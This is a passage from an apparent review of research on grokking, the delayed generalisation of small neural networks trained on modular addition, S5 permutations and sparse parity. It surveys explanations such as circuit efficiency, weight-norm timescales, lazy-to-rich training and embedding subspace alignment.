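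Replacing weight decay with dropout also produced grokking. These networks used between five and nine frequencies, but their embeddings did not concentrate on those frequencies as the main network's did. The Gini coefficient, which rose clearly in the main run, would have been a poor guide to their progress. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, another common way to discourage overfitting, never produced grokking.

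### The same phases on a different task

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on the S5 task, which combines rearrangements of five objects. The order of two rearrangements usually matters, so the network cannot represent them as positions on a circle, but it can represent them as matrices, square grids of numbers whose product can also depend on their order.

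The circuit they found turns each input into a matrix and multiplies the two matrices. It compares the product with each candidate answer's matrix by multiplying the product by that matrix's inverse and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is highest when the candidate is correct. The circuit for modular addition works the same way, because a rotation by an angle is a two-by-two matrix of sines and cosines.

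The main network in this study used two sets of matrices. One gives each rearrangement a four-by-four matrix, and the other gives it a single number, +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. With the four-by-four matrices, the right answer has a trace of 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap has a trace of 2. The signs widen this gap by adding 1 to the right answer and subtracting 1 from the other. The two sets complement each other, as several frequencies do in modular addition.

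This network had no attention heads and only 128 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs for 250,000 epochs, again with a weight decay of 1. To measure restricted loss, they kept only the circuit's products in the neuron activations, and to measure excluded loss, they removed those products. The original measures filtered the final scores instead. The products occupied 17 directions, one for each entry of the four-by-four matrix and one for the sign.

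The researchers found the same three phases, which they said partly overlapped. Memorisation lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation until epoch 87,000 and cleanup until epoch 120,000. Excluded loss rose during circuit formation while training and test loss stayed flat. Restricted loss had started to fall by the end of that phase and was still falling during cleanup. Here too, the circuit began to form long before the jump but was not complete when the jump came.

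One part of the circuit, the signs, contributed to the scores from about epoch 250, before the network had finished memorising. The other part, the four-by-four matrices, appeared only around epoch 50,000. The signs cannot solve the task alone, because they rule out only half of the 120 candidates. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks of other sizes. Some never generalised, but these too learned the signs early. A network can therefore start forming the circuit without completing it.

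The circuit also does not always finish forming at a single moment. With a different random seed, test loss fell and levelled off, then fell again at around epoch 100,000, when the network learned a set of five-by-five matrices.

The study covered seven groups (sets of elements with a rule for combining them, such as S5 or addition modulo 113), but the researchers reported the phases in detail only for the main S5 network. For the others, they gave the two losses at the end of training. In four transformers that learned addition modulo 113, the restricted loss averaged 0.02, although the test loss averaged less than 0.000001. The directions the researchers kept probably left out something that at least one of these networks was using, which shows how much the measures depend on identifying the whole circuit.

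### Measuring progress without predicting the jump

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their measures are specific to small networks and one task, and that finding them took a lot of manual work. They produced grokking on three other tasks, including five-digit addition with 700 training examples, but did not develop measures of circuit formation for those tasks.

The measures also depend on hindsight. To calculate restricted loss at epoch 5,000, a researcher needs the key frequencies, which the 2023 study read from the weights of the trained network. These frequencies differ between seeds, so they can't be carried over from one run to another. For excluded loss, the researchers suggested removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest resulting loss, which they reported gave broadly similar curves. This method doesn't need the trained network, but it does require knowing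 in advance that the task calls for a circuit based on frequencies. Choosing a measure after seeing the result also calls for controls, which these experiments only partly provided.

Even with a measure available during training, the researchers could not have predicted when the jump would come, because they had no theory of how far restricted loss must fall, or excluded loss rise, before test accuracy improves. The networks trained from the five seeds, for example, all finished memorising at about the same time but jumped at different times.

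Most later work has the same limitation. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues wrote that researchers usually derive a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training. They found that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings was retrospective, and called for researchers to test such signals by making predictions before the outcome is known.

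## Why test accuracy lags: competition between memorising and generalising circuits

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained contained a partly working generalising circuit for thousands of epochs but still failed on unseen inputs, because the memorising circuit outweighed the generalising circuit's effect on the output.

### How a working circuit can go unnoticed

Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers to an unseen sum. The generalising circuit raises the correct answer's score by g, while the memorising circuit adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation m to each of the 113 scores. This is only an illustration, since a real memorising circuit's output is not pure noise and a real generalising circuit also raises the scores of some wrong answers.

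The network is right when g plus the noise on the correct answer exceeds the largest of the other 112 noise values. With φ for the density of a standard normal variable and Φ for its cumulative distribution,

accuracy = ∫ φ(z) Φ(z + g/m)¹¹² dz

so accuracy depends only on the ratio g/m. The largest of 112 noise values is typically about 2.5m, and a signal much weaker than that rarely changes the answer. The table gives the accuracy for four ratios, along with the average test loss if m = 1.

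| g/m | Test accuracy | Test loss (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 |
| 1.25 | 12% | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 48% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.9 |

The first increase of 1.25 in the signal adds 11 percentage points of accuracy, and the next adds 36. Accuracy would therefore rise slowly at first and then rapidly, even if the circuit strengthened at a constant rate.

Test accuracy would follow a similar path if the generalising circuit were complete from the start and only the noise changed. Suppose the generalising signal g stays fixed, g/m starts at 0.05, and weight decay halves the memorisation noise m every 1,000 steps. The ratio reaches 1.25 after about 4,600 steps and 5 after another 2,000. Test accuracy would therefore plateau and then jump whether the network was slowly building the rule or slowly losing its memorised answers.

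### Is the jump an artefact of measuring accuracy?

If smooth internal change can produce a jump in accuracy, the jump may come only from how researchers measure performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. If an answer has ten tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) and counts as correct only when all ten are right, then raising the accuracy per token from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

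Accuracy in modular addition has a threshold too, because only the highest-scoring answer counts. Test loss has no threshold, and in the illustration it falls steadily from the start, by about 1.2 for each of the first two increases in the signal. A plot of it would show no plateau.

Real networks behave differently. In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, test loss stayed flat during circuit formation and then dropped suddenly. In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, test loss rose for most of the plateau. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found the same delay in both accuracy and loss on sparse parity. They used hinge loss, which falls linearly as the correct answer's lead grows and stays at zero once the lead is large enough.

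Some of the flatness may come from how researchers plot these curves. A plot that covers losses from 10 down to 10⁻⁷ needs a logarithmic axis, on which a fall from 5 to 3 is barely visible. But a logarithmic axis would not make a falling loss look like a rising one. The threshold steepens a jump in accuracy that would happen without it.

Barez and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence in language models, but that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics within single training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random seeds, measuring the loss on each answer's worst token instead of exact matches. The results still fell into separate clusters.

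A continuous metric can also improve when the ability does not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) illustrates this with the Brier score, the squared error of a model's predicted probabilities. Suppose each question has four options and the correct answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average error of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% has an error of 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

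### Circuit efficiency

If the drop in test loss is real, something must shift the balance between the two circuits after the model answers the training examples correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that weight decay does this. Their theory compares circuits by efficiency, meaning how large a score a circuit produces for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

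Training in their experiments minimises

total loss = training loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of weight decay. The training loss keeps falling as the correct answers' scores grow, even at 100% accuracy, but larger scores usually require larger weights. Moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one keeps the scores high and reduces the penalty.

Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 1 for each point of lead it gives the correct answer, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2. Suppose also that the circuits use separate weights and that lead grows in proportion to norm. A lead of 10 points then requires a squared norm of 20² = 400 from the memorising circuit alone, or 10² = 100 from the generalising circuit alone. The total squared norm is smallest, at 8² + 4² = 80, when the generalising circuit supplies 8 points and the memorising circuit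 supplies 2.

In a deep network, the correct answer's lead over the others grows more than proportionally with the weight norm, because the effects of enlarging each layer multiply. Concentrating the weight in one circuit can then produce the same lead with a smaller norm than splitting it between two. Varma and colleagues proved for a simplified model that either concentrating or splitting can win out, depending on how scores grow with weights.

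They said that grokking follows from three conditions:

1. The network can fit the training data with a circuit that generalises or with one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit forms more slowly, so the memorising circuit dominates at first.

Varma and colleagues assume the third condition rather than derive it. To show that the three conditions together are sufficient, they built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. One table was right on all inputs, and the other was right on the training inputs but confidently wrong on the test inputs. Training adjusted only the strength of each table.

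Each table's strength was the product of two numbers, w₁ and w₂. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so a table that starts with a tiny w₂ strengthens slowly. The researchers gave the generalising table a much smaller starting value than the memorising one. The generalising table grew appreciably only from around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising table, and test loss fell. When both started with the same value, test loss fell along with training loss. When the generalising table was less efficient, it never grew.

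In the simulation, test accuracy lags because the generalising circuit develops slowly, but only because the researchers made it do so. Their evidence that the circuit develops late in real networks came from measurements by Nanda and colleagues. They said their theory doesn't explain, among other puzzles, why the circuit is slow to develop.

### The critical dataset size

The theory also predicts that which circuit eventually wins depends on the size of the training set. A generalising circuit can handle an extra training example without changing, so its efficiency should stay the same as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its efficiency should fall. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, below which the network should end up memorising.

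Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers that each had only one kind of circuit. They trained networks on random answers to get pure memorisation. For pure generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which the generalising circuit's sines and cosines accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, perhaps because some sets of frequencies can produce a given score with smaller weights.

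The researchers then predicted an effect they believed nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. To test this, they took networks that had trained on all the pairs and reached 100% test accuracy, and continued training them on a subset. The networks kept their test accuracy when the subset was large, but lost almost all of it when the subset was below a certain size.

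Neural networks often forget one task when they train on another, but here the researchers removed examples without adding new ones. The theory also predicted that accuracy would drop sharply around one dataset size and that the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay. The experiments confirmed both. Ungrokking is strong evidence that the two circuits compete, because the network goes back to memorising even though its generalising circuit is already complete.

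Near the critical size, both circuits might also end up contributing to the output, which would give middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. Under their theory it is possible but not guaranteed, since one circuit could end up producing the output alone. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or passed through several plateaus before they generalised fully.

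Varma and colleagues found that accuracy changes sharply with the balance between the circuits, so it is not surprising that semi-grokking is rare. The simple two-circuit picture explains the intermediate plateaus less well. The researchers suggested that a network may contain several generalising circuits, and that the more efficient ones take longer to learn.

The size of this range also affects how to interpret earlier failures to generalise. Nanda and colleagues reported that networks trained on 20% of the pairs, about 2,550, did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. That is more data than any of these 200 runs had, so those networks may have needed more time rather than more examples.

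Varma and colleagues considered their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since grokking can happen without it. They suggested that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, generalisation can come late even without weight decay.

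Weight decay also doesn't guarantee generalisation. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that minimising the weights only spaces the embeddings more evenly. In their analysis, the network answers an unseen pair correctly only if suitable training pairs lie close enough to it, so an uneven choice of training pairs can keep test accuracy below 100% no matter how long training lasts.

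### A few neurons take over

Efficiency doesn't show where a circuit is in the network, but Merrill and colleagues could identify the neurons involved on sparse parity. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to find the three relevant inputs among 40, using 1,000 examples. At each stage of training, they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights as long as the network's answers stayed the same. While the network was failing on new inputs, the remaining neurons formed a large, dense group. After test accuracy jumped, only six to eight neurons remained in each of the five networks.

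Merrill and colleagues then traced these few neurons back through training. Their average weight norm was about the same as that of the other neurons until slightly before the jump, then grew rapidly while that of the others declined. By the end of the jump, the small group could reproduce the whole network's answers by itself.

This account attributes the jump in test accuracy to the rapid growth of a generalising subnetwork that competes with the rest of the network. It doesn't explain the delay before that growth. Norm measures only the size of a neuron's weights, so the few neurons in the subnetwork could have been shifting their weights towards the relevant inputs without their norms standing out. Barak and colleagues had found such early changes on the same type of task.

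In a newer experiment on modular addition, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that neurons specialise earlier relative to the jump in test accuracy. It measured how evenly a circuit is spread across neurons, using a number that falls as the circuit becomes concentrated in fewer of them. In five networks, this number was between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%. A closely matched set-up ended at 0.57 after 20,000 epochs, so most of the concentration seems to happen during the delay rather than in a later clean-up phase.

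Merrill and colleagues also showed that "memorising" can be an inexact description. In a transformer that learned modular addition, test accuracy before the jump was above chance and matched the share of test pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) was in the training data. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before the jump was close to zero.

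### Large weights at the start

Lyu, Jin and colleagues explained the delay without separate memorising and generalising circuits in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). In their theory, training favours one kind of solution early and another later. They multiplied the starting weights by a large number α and used a small weight decay λ. In the networks they studied, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is usually the number of layers, so when the weights are large, a slight change in their direction changes the output enough to fit the training data.

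The network then behaves like a kernel classifier, a linear classifier whose features stay fixed during training. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but their direction hardly changes:

size of the weights at time t ≈ αe^(−λt) × their size before scaling

As the weights shrink, their direction has to change more for the network to keep fitting the data. Apart from a slowly varying factor, the required change is 1/(αe^(−λt))^L. With α = 100 and L = 2, it is about 0.01 halfway to time (ln α)/λ and 0.1 three-quarters of the way. At (ln α)/λ it reaches 1, and the weights can no longer stay near their starting direction.

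Lyu and colleagues proved that the switch happens around this time and becomes sharper relative to the total delay as α grows. After the switch, weight decay pushes the network towards solutions that separate the training answers as widely as possible for a given weight norm. If such a solution generalises and the kernel solution does not, the network groks.

The solution a network reaches late in training can generalise worse than the early one. On a dataset that suited the early solution, a network reached perfect training and test accuracy, and then its test accuracy dropped. Lyu and colleagues called this misgrokking. It shows that small weights help generalisation only when the task lets the generalising solution work with smaller weights than the alternative, as Varma and colleagues also assumed.

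In experiments on addition modulo 97, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both lengthened the delay, as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

The theory attributes the delay to the time weight decay takes to shrink the large starting weights. During that time the weights change direction only as much as the kernel solution requires, so little of the generalising solution should exist before the switch. This conflicts with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues measured. However, the proofs apply in the limit of very large starting weights, and may not describe the transformers in that study well.

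### Does the weight norm set the delay?

The delay formula discussed earlier depends on how far the weights have to shrink. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a close variant in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, where the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio (the squared weight norm at memorisation divided by that after grokking) and inversely proportional to γ, the rate at which the weights contract. For ordinary gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the weight decay, and for AdamW it is at least that large. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction at each step. With a measured γ of 0.00141 per step and a constant of proportionality of 1, a norm ratio of 7.5 gives a delay of about 1,400 steps, while a ratio of 28.5 gives only about 2,400.

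Across 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, and it rose with the logarithm of the norm ratio. Predictions made at memorisation had an average error of 34.6%. The theory treats the delay as the time needed to remove excess weight, and assumes that a low-norm generalising solution is available at the end.

Other measurements only partly agree. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fitted results from 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers and found that the time to generalise was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.64, rather than −1. Doubling the weight decay would then cut the time by about 36%, rather than by half. Doubling the training data cut it by about three quarters.

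The norm ratio does not easily explain why more data shortens the delay. Varma and colleagues found that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the generalising circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. More data should therefore raise the ratio and lengthen the delay. Since the delay shortens instead, something besides how far the norm has to fall must be changing, perhaps how fast the generalising circuit forms.

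A more direct test is to control the norm during training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let networks train freely on addition modulo 59. When test accuracy jumped, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the networks trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs, which suggested that the norm had to fall to a critical value. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

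The networks grokked at every value of the norm. The median time to grok was 1,492 steps when the norm was 15% below its usual value at the jump, 4,077 at the usual value, 13,426 at 15% above it and 27,925 at 30% above it. Over most of this range, each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely made little difference.

The jump therefore doesn't require small weights, but large weights delay it. This also changes how to interpret the earlier experiment in which freezing the size of the weights appeared to prevent grokking. At 30% above the usual norm, none of the 16 networks had generalised by step 20,000, so all of them would have looked like failures in an experiment that stopped then. By step 30,000, at least 12 had generalised.

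The law has limits. In an attention model without layer normalisation (a step that rescales a network's activations), the delay grew about twice as steeply with the norm. With layer normalisation, the total norm no longer controlled the delay, because the network's output depended on it differently.

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) added a training objective that encouraged the network to group inputs by their sum, which also raised the weight norm to two or three times its usual value. Of 30 such networks, 22 generalised. When he imposed the same norms on networks trained without this objective, none of 15 generalised. Large norms are a serious obstacle for ordinary training, but a network that is forming useful structure can generalise despite them.

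Holding the norm fixed also doesn't show whether the network is building a circuit or removing one, because training can still move weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one while the total stays the same. In the networks whose norm was not fixed, the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies at about the same time as the norm fell. Truong and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits and described the link as one of timing only.

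### Building the circuit or removing memorisation?

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) compares explanations by asking what changes during the plateau. By that standard, Kim gives the clearest account based on removal. He analysed linear models in which part of the weights has no effect on the training answers but spoils the answers to new inputs. Since the training data do not act on this part, only weight decay reduces it, on a timescale of

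(1 − β)/(ηλ) steps

where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and β the momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. The delay in a network learning modular addition followed the same scaling. But many theories predict that stronger weight decay shortens the delay, so this agreement does not show that removal alone is responsible.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, attributed the delay to slow changes in the network's representation. Their two "clocks" are the time the classifier needs to bring the training loss below a target and the time the representation needs to become simple. If the correct answer's lead keeps growing at a constant rate, the training loss falls exponentially, so each tenfold reduction takes the same number of steps. The representation's structure approaches its final form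 much more slowly, following a power law in time. If the remaining distance falls as 1/t, for example, each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the last.

In a deep linear network, weight decay simplifies the representation by shrinking its weaker components the most, so the same process builds a simple representation and removes the clutter. Tan and colleagues proved their results for these networks under specific assumptions about the late stages of training. For networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, the argument holds only while each training example keeps activating the same neurons.

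Without examining circuits, Song and Ye measured how long transformers of different sizes took to generalise on modular division and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger models did both faster, but memorisation sped up more. In small models generalisation was faster, which explains why they often showed no delay.

The model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking became consistent (a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes), although grokking began in models about 32% smaller. Formulas fitted to these results predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, where half of the table is too much data to memorise quickly. Some models still did so for 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did for 193, 197 or 199.

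This supports the idea that grokking needs a generalising solution that develops more slowly than memorisation, but it doesn't explain why that solution is slower. The time to generalise is measured until test accuracy is high, so it includes any time the network spends removing memorised answers.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found memorisation and generalisation inside the same neurons. They trained a two-layer network on 75% of the input pairs for addition modulo 23. While the network was memorising, several frequencies grew in each neuron, with one already ahead of the others. The network that fitted the training data was thus a distorted version of the final solution rather than an unrelated lookup table.

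In the next stage, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence and slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%. He and colleagues proved how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron under simplified conditions with small starting weights, but their description of the stages of grokking comes from experiments.

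In this network, the total weight norm was still growing when test loss fell, whereas in the freely trained networks of Truong, Doan and colleagues, the norm was shrinking when the jump came. A falling total norm is therefore not a reliable sign that memorisation is giving way, because the useful frequency within a single neuron can grow by more than the others shrink.

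## What the network builds during the plateau

The weight norm is a single number, so it cannot show what a network has learned. Researchers have also measured the network's features, the internal representations its readout uses to produce answers. In some experiments they supplied useful features, withheld them or encouraged the wrong ones to see how the delay changed.

### Lazy and rich training

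Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that networks grok because they learn useful features late. At first, a network can be in the lazy regime, where its weights move so little that its output is close to a linear function of their movement:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives how strongly each weight affects the output for the input x. These gradients act as fixed features, and training only changes how they are combined, as in the kernel classifier that Lyu and colleagues described. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

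Multiplying a network's output by a large factor α can by itself make the network lazy, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the training data. Large starting weights have the same effect, and Kumar and colleagues argued that this is why such weights lengthen the delay before test accuracy rises.

In their main example, a two-layer network had to learn the square of its input along one unknown direction. If the input has D dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² training examples to generalise, while a network that learns features can do so with on the order of D. With a number of examples between these two, a network can first fit its training data lazily and fail on new inputs, then generalise once it finds the direction. Their network did this with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It first fitted a linear function of the input, which cannot represent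 a square, and test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights began to line up with the right direction, and test loss fell.

The weight norm increased during this run. It also increased when the researchers trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, using 90% of the pairs. These two cases don't fit explanations that require the weights to shrink, such as circuit efficiency.

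Changing α also changed the delay in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. With α = 0.15, the delay almost disappeared. With α = 0.5, it disappeared when the researchers raised weight decay from 1 to 5, and it returned when they then raised α to 1.4. But this transformer still grokked even though it was lazy only briefly, with its loss soon departing from that of the linear approximation. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the move from lazy to rich training is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism" for delayed feature learning.

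### How much of the improvement comes before the jump?

In some versions of the lazy-to-rich account, features can improve throughout the plateau. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the rich phase as much slower than the lazy one, and Boursier and colleagues derived a slow drift from the lazy solution towards the rich one. A stricter version, in which features stay unchanged until the jump and only then become useful, would contradict the 2023 measurements.

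In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the strict reading. They split each network into a readout, the last linear layer, and an encoder, everything before it. They measured how well the encoder separated inputs with different correct answers.

Their measure, critical dimension, treats the representations of all inputs with the same answer as a cloud of points. If the clouds are well separated, a flat boundary can still divide them after a random projection has discarded most of the dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions that must remain for such a boundary to exist half of the time, so a lower value means a better representation.

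A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from asking whether the best possible readout would succeed. Two clouds of points have their centres at +1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, and each has a horizontal standard deviation of 0.5. A vertical boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, however far the clouds stretch vertically. If the points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees, the best boundary on that line is still right 97.5% of the time when the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but only about 58% of the time when it is 5. With the larger vertical spread, a readout can use the representation only if it has found almost exactly the right direction.

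Chou and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network and a transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, the S5 task, and sparse parity with three relevant inputs out of 40. They used three seeds per combination and calculated how much of the total fall in critical dimension had occurred before test accuracy began to rise.

| Inputs | Share of the improvement before the jump began |
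|---|---|
| Training data | roughly 20% to 80%, depending on task and network |
| Test data | roughly 5% to 50%, depending on task and network |

The test figures are more relevant, because a network that memorises its training answers also has to separate the training inputs by answer. At the top of the range, half of the improvement on unseen inputs came before the jump, which clearly contradicts the strict reading. At the bottom, 5% came before the jump, so for that combination of task and network, the older account is nearly right about when most of the useful structure appears.

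The choice of phases raises these percentages in one way and lowers them in another. The period "before the jump" includes the time the network spends fitting its training data, so the plateau itself contributed less than the table suggests. But Chou and colleagues dated the start of the jump very early, when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum (60% for sparse parity). With the 95% threshold common in other studies, more of the improvement would have counted as coming before the jump. The average for the transformer on sparse parity is also less reliable than the other five, because the transformer grokked on that task with only one of the three seeds.

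### A readout that favours the training data

The encoder might be improving even while the network fails on new inputs, because the readout does not use the improvement. To study this, Chou and colleagues measured whether inputs with the same answer had more similar representations than inputs with different answers. Under simplifying assumptions, this similarity determines how fast the loss would initially fall if a new readout were trained on the current features.

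The similarity was higher for training inputs than for test inputs. In the feed-forward network learning S5, this gap peaked around when training accuracy reached 100% and shrank towards zero as the network grokked. In most combinations of task and network, the average gap was largest during the plateau. Training therefore pushed the readout in a direction that suited the training examples better than unseen ones. Chou and colleagues described grokking as two processes at different speeds: the readout quickly adapts to the training data, while the encoder slowly improves until the same readout works on all inputs.

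Networks that did not grok had a much smaller gap, but they also differed in other ways. On S5, for example, they trained on 75% of the pairs, compared with 40 to 42% for the networks that grokked, and more training data would by itself make training and test inputs look more alike. The measure also uses only the encoder's features, so it shows where training would push the readout, not what the readout has already learned.

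Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that refitted readouts generalised thousands of updates before the network did. They also proved that an encoder can be this far ahead of the network's own readout in networks with one hidden layer that learn addition modulo a large prime. Over a limited stretch of training, the training loss stays within 5% of a fixed level. A new readout fitted to the training pairs is accurate on unseen pairs from the first update, but the network's own readout becomes accurate only at the end. The theorem assumes specially constructed starting weights, and they did not prove that a network with ordinary random starting weights would reach such a state.

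### Calculating the destination before training

These measurements show that features improve before the jump, but not that the delay depends on them. To test whether it does, Jeong and colleagues worked out in advance which features a network would need, then supplied or withheld them.

They studied tasks based on groups, mainly S5. Their network has an embedding for each of the 120 rearrangements, so reading one coordinate across all the embeddings gives a list of 120 numbers. Any such list is a sum of certain basic patterns, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies, and the researchers could calculate these patterns from the group's multiplication table. For modular addition, the patterns are sines and cosines. For S5, they come from matrices like those that Chughtai and colleagues found. The sign, for example, gives one pattern, and a set of four-by-four matrices gives 16.

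The network needs a set of patterns that tells every rearrangement apart, and it needs the whole set because the product of two matrices depends on all their entries. On S5, the smallest suitable set has 16 patterns, so the network can do the task with embeddings confined to 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Jeong and colleagues called these 16 dimensions the right subspace. They proved that the symmetry of the task leaves only two candidates of this size. Training does not have to respect that symmetry, so they had to test experimentally whether networks use the subspace.

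When the researchers kept the embeddings inside the right subspace during training, the median step at which test accuracy reached 95% fell from 64,050 to 150. Networks whose embeddings were projected onto that subspace only once, before training, grokked within 240 to 270 steps. With a random subspace of the same size, the networks never fitted their training data, and with only half of the required patterns they never grokked. The delay also shrank sharply on twelve groups of up to 720 elements and in transformers with up to twelve layers.

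The rest of the network still had to learn to combine the embeddings and read out the answer, but this took only about 150 steps. Almost all of the usual delay therefore depends on the embeddings. This result doesn't rule out that removing memorised answers also takes time in an ordinary run, because the networks with the right subspace had little chance to memorise. They generalised in about 150 steps, while ordinary networks took up to 390 steps just to fit the training data.

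**Starting closer.** Jeong and colleagues also rotated the starting embeddings so that a chosen fraction α₀ of their squared size lay in the right subspace. They called this fraction the alignment (the α here has nothing to do with the output scale above). Random embeddings have an alignment of about 16/120, or 0.133. Before collecting the data, the researchers wrote down five possible formulas for how the alignment affects the number of steps τ until the network groks. The best fit was the one they had expected:

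τ = t₀ + C α₀^(−p)

where t₀, C and p are constants estimated from the runs. With their main estimate of p, 3.2, doubling the alignment shortens the part of the delay that depends on it about ninefold.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it only to runs with rotated embeddings, then used it to predict the median delay for ordinary runs. It predicted 63,158 steps, which was off by 1.4%, while the four rejected formulas were off by at least 29%. Rotating the embeddings towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect on the delay. But the formula does not explain why delays differ widely among ordinary runs, which all start with an alignment of about 0.133. The exponent also changed to 4.4 with a second set of seeds, and the researchers have not established the mechanism behind the formula.

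**Withholding the subspace.** If the embeddings contain only the sign, the network can narrow the answer to 60 candidates but cannot choose between them, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/60. In one version of this experiment, all ten networks got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, or 1.7%. Across 163 combinations of group, task and restriction, final accuracy differed from the predicted ceiling by an average of 3.0% of the ceiling's value.

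These results confirm that the ceiling was calculated correctly, but any network that could not tell its inputs apart would fail. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged this and said that only the timing results support their claim that the delay is a search for the right subspace.

### What happens in an undisturbed run?

Jeong and colleagues also tracked the alignment in the twenty ordinary runs. The median rose from 0.133 at the start to 0.545 when the networks grokked and 0.905 at the end of training, so just over half of the increase came before test accuracy reached 95%. Eight of the twenty networks generalised fully without ever exceeding an alignment of 0.58, which shows, as the 2023 measurements did, that a network could generalise before its circuit was complete.

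Early in the plateau, at step 10,000, the sign made up 96% of the part of the network's output that followed the group's structure. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that their network learned the sign first. The patterns that eventually solved the task began to grow only midway through the plateau. They overtook the sign shortly before the plateau ended, then the memorised part of the output disappeared, and then test accuracy finished rising.

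An early internal signal can therefore come from a part of the finished solution that cannot solve the task alone. Despite the 96% figure, the remaining patterns may still have been useful at step 10,000, because once the sign has narrowed the answer to 60 candidates, even a weak additional pattern can help to choose between them.

To test whether the alignment affects the delay or merely reflects progress, the researchers paused ordinary runs, rotated the embeddings towards the right subspace and resumed training. Rotating at step 5,000, long after the networks had memorised their training data, shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2 (the median of five seeds). The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4. Rotating the embeddings the other way did not lengthen the delay, because training reversed the change within 1,400 steps. The delay therefore does not depend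 simply on how much further the embeddings have to rotate.

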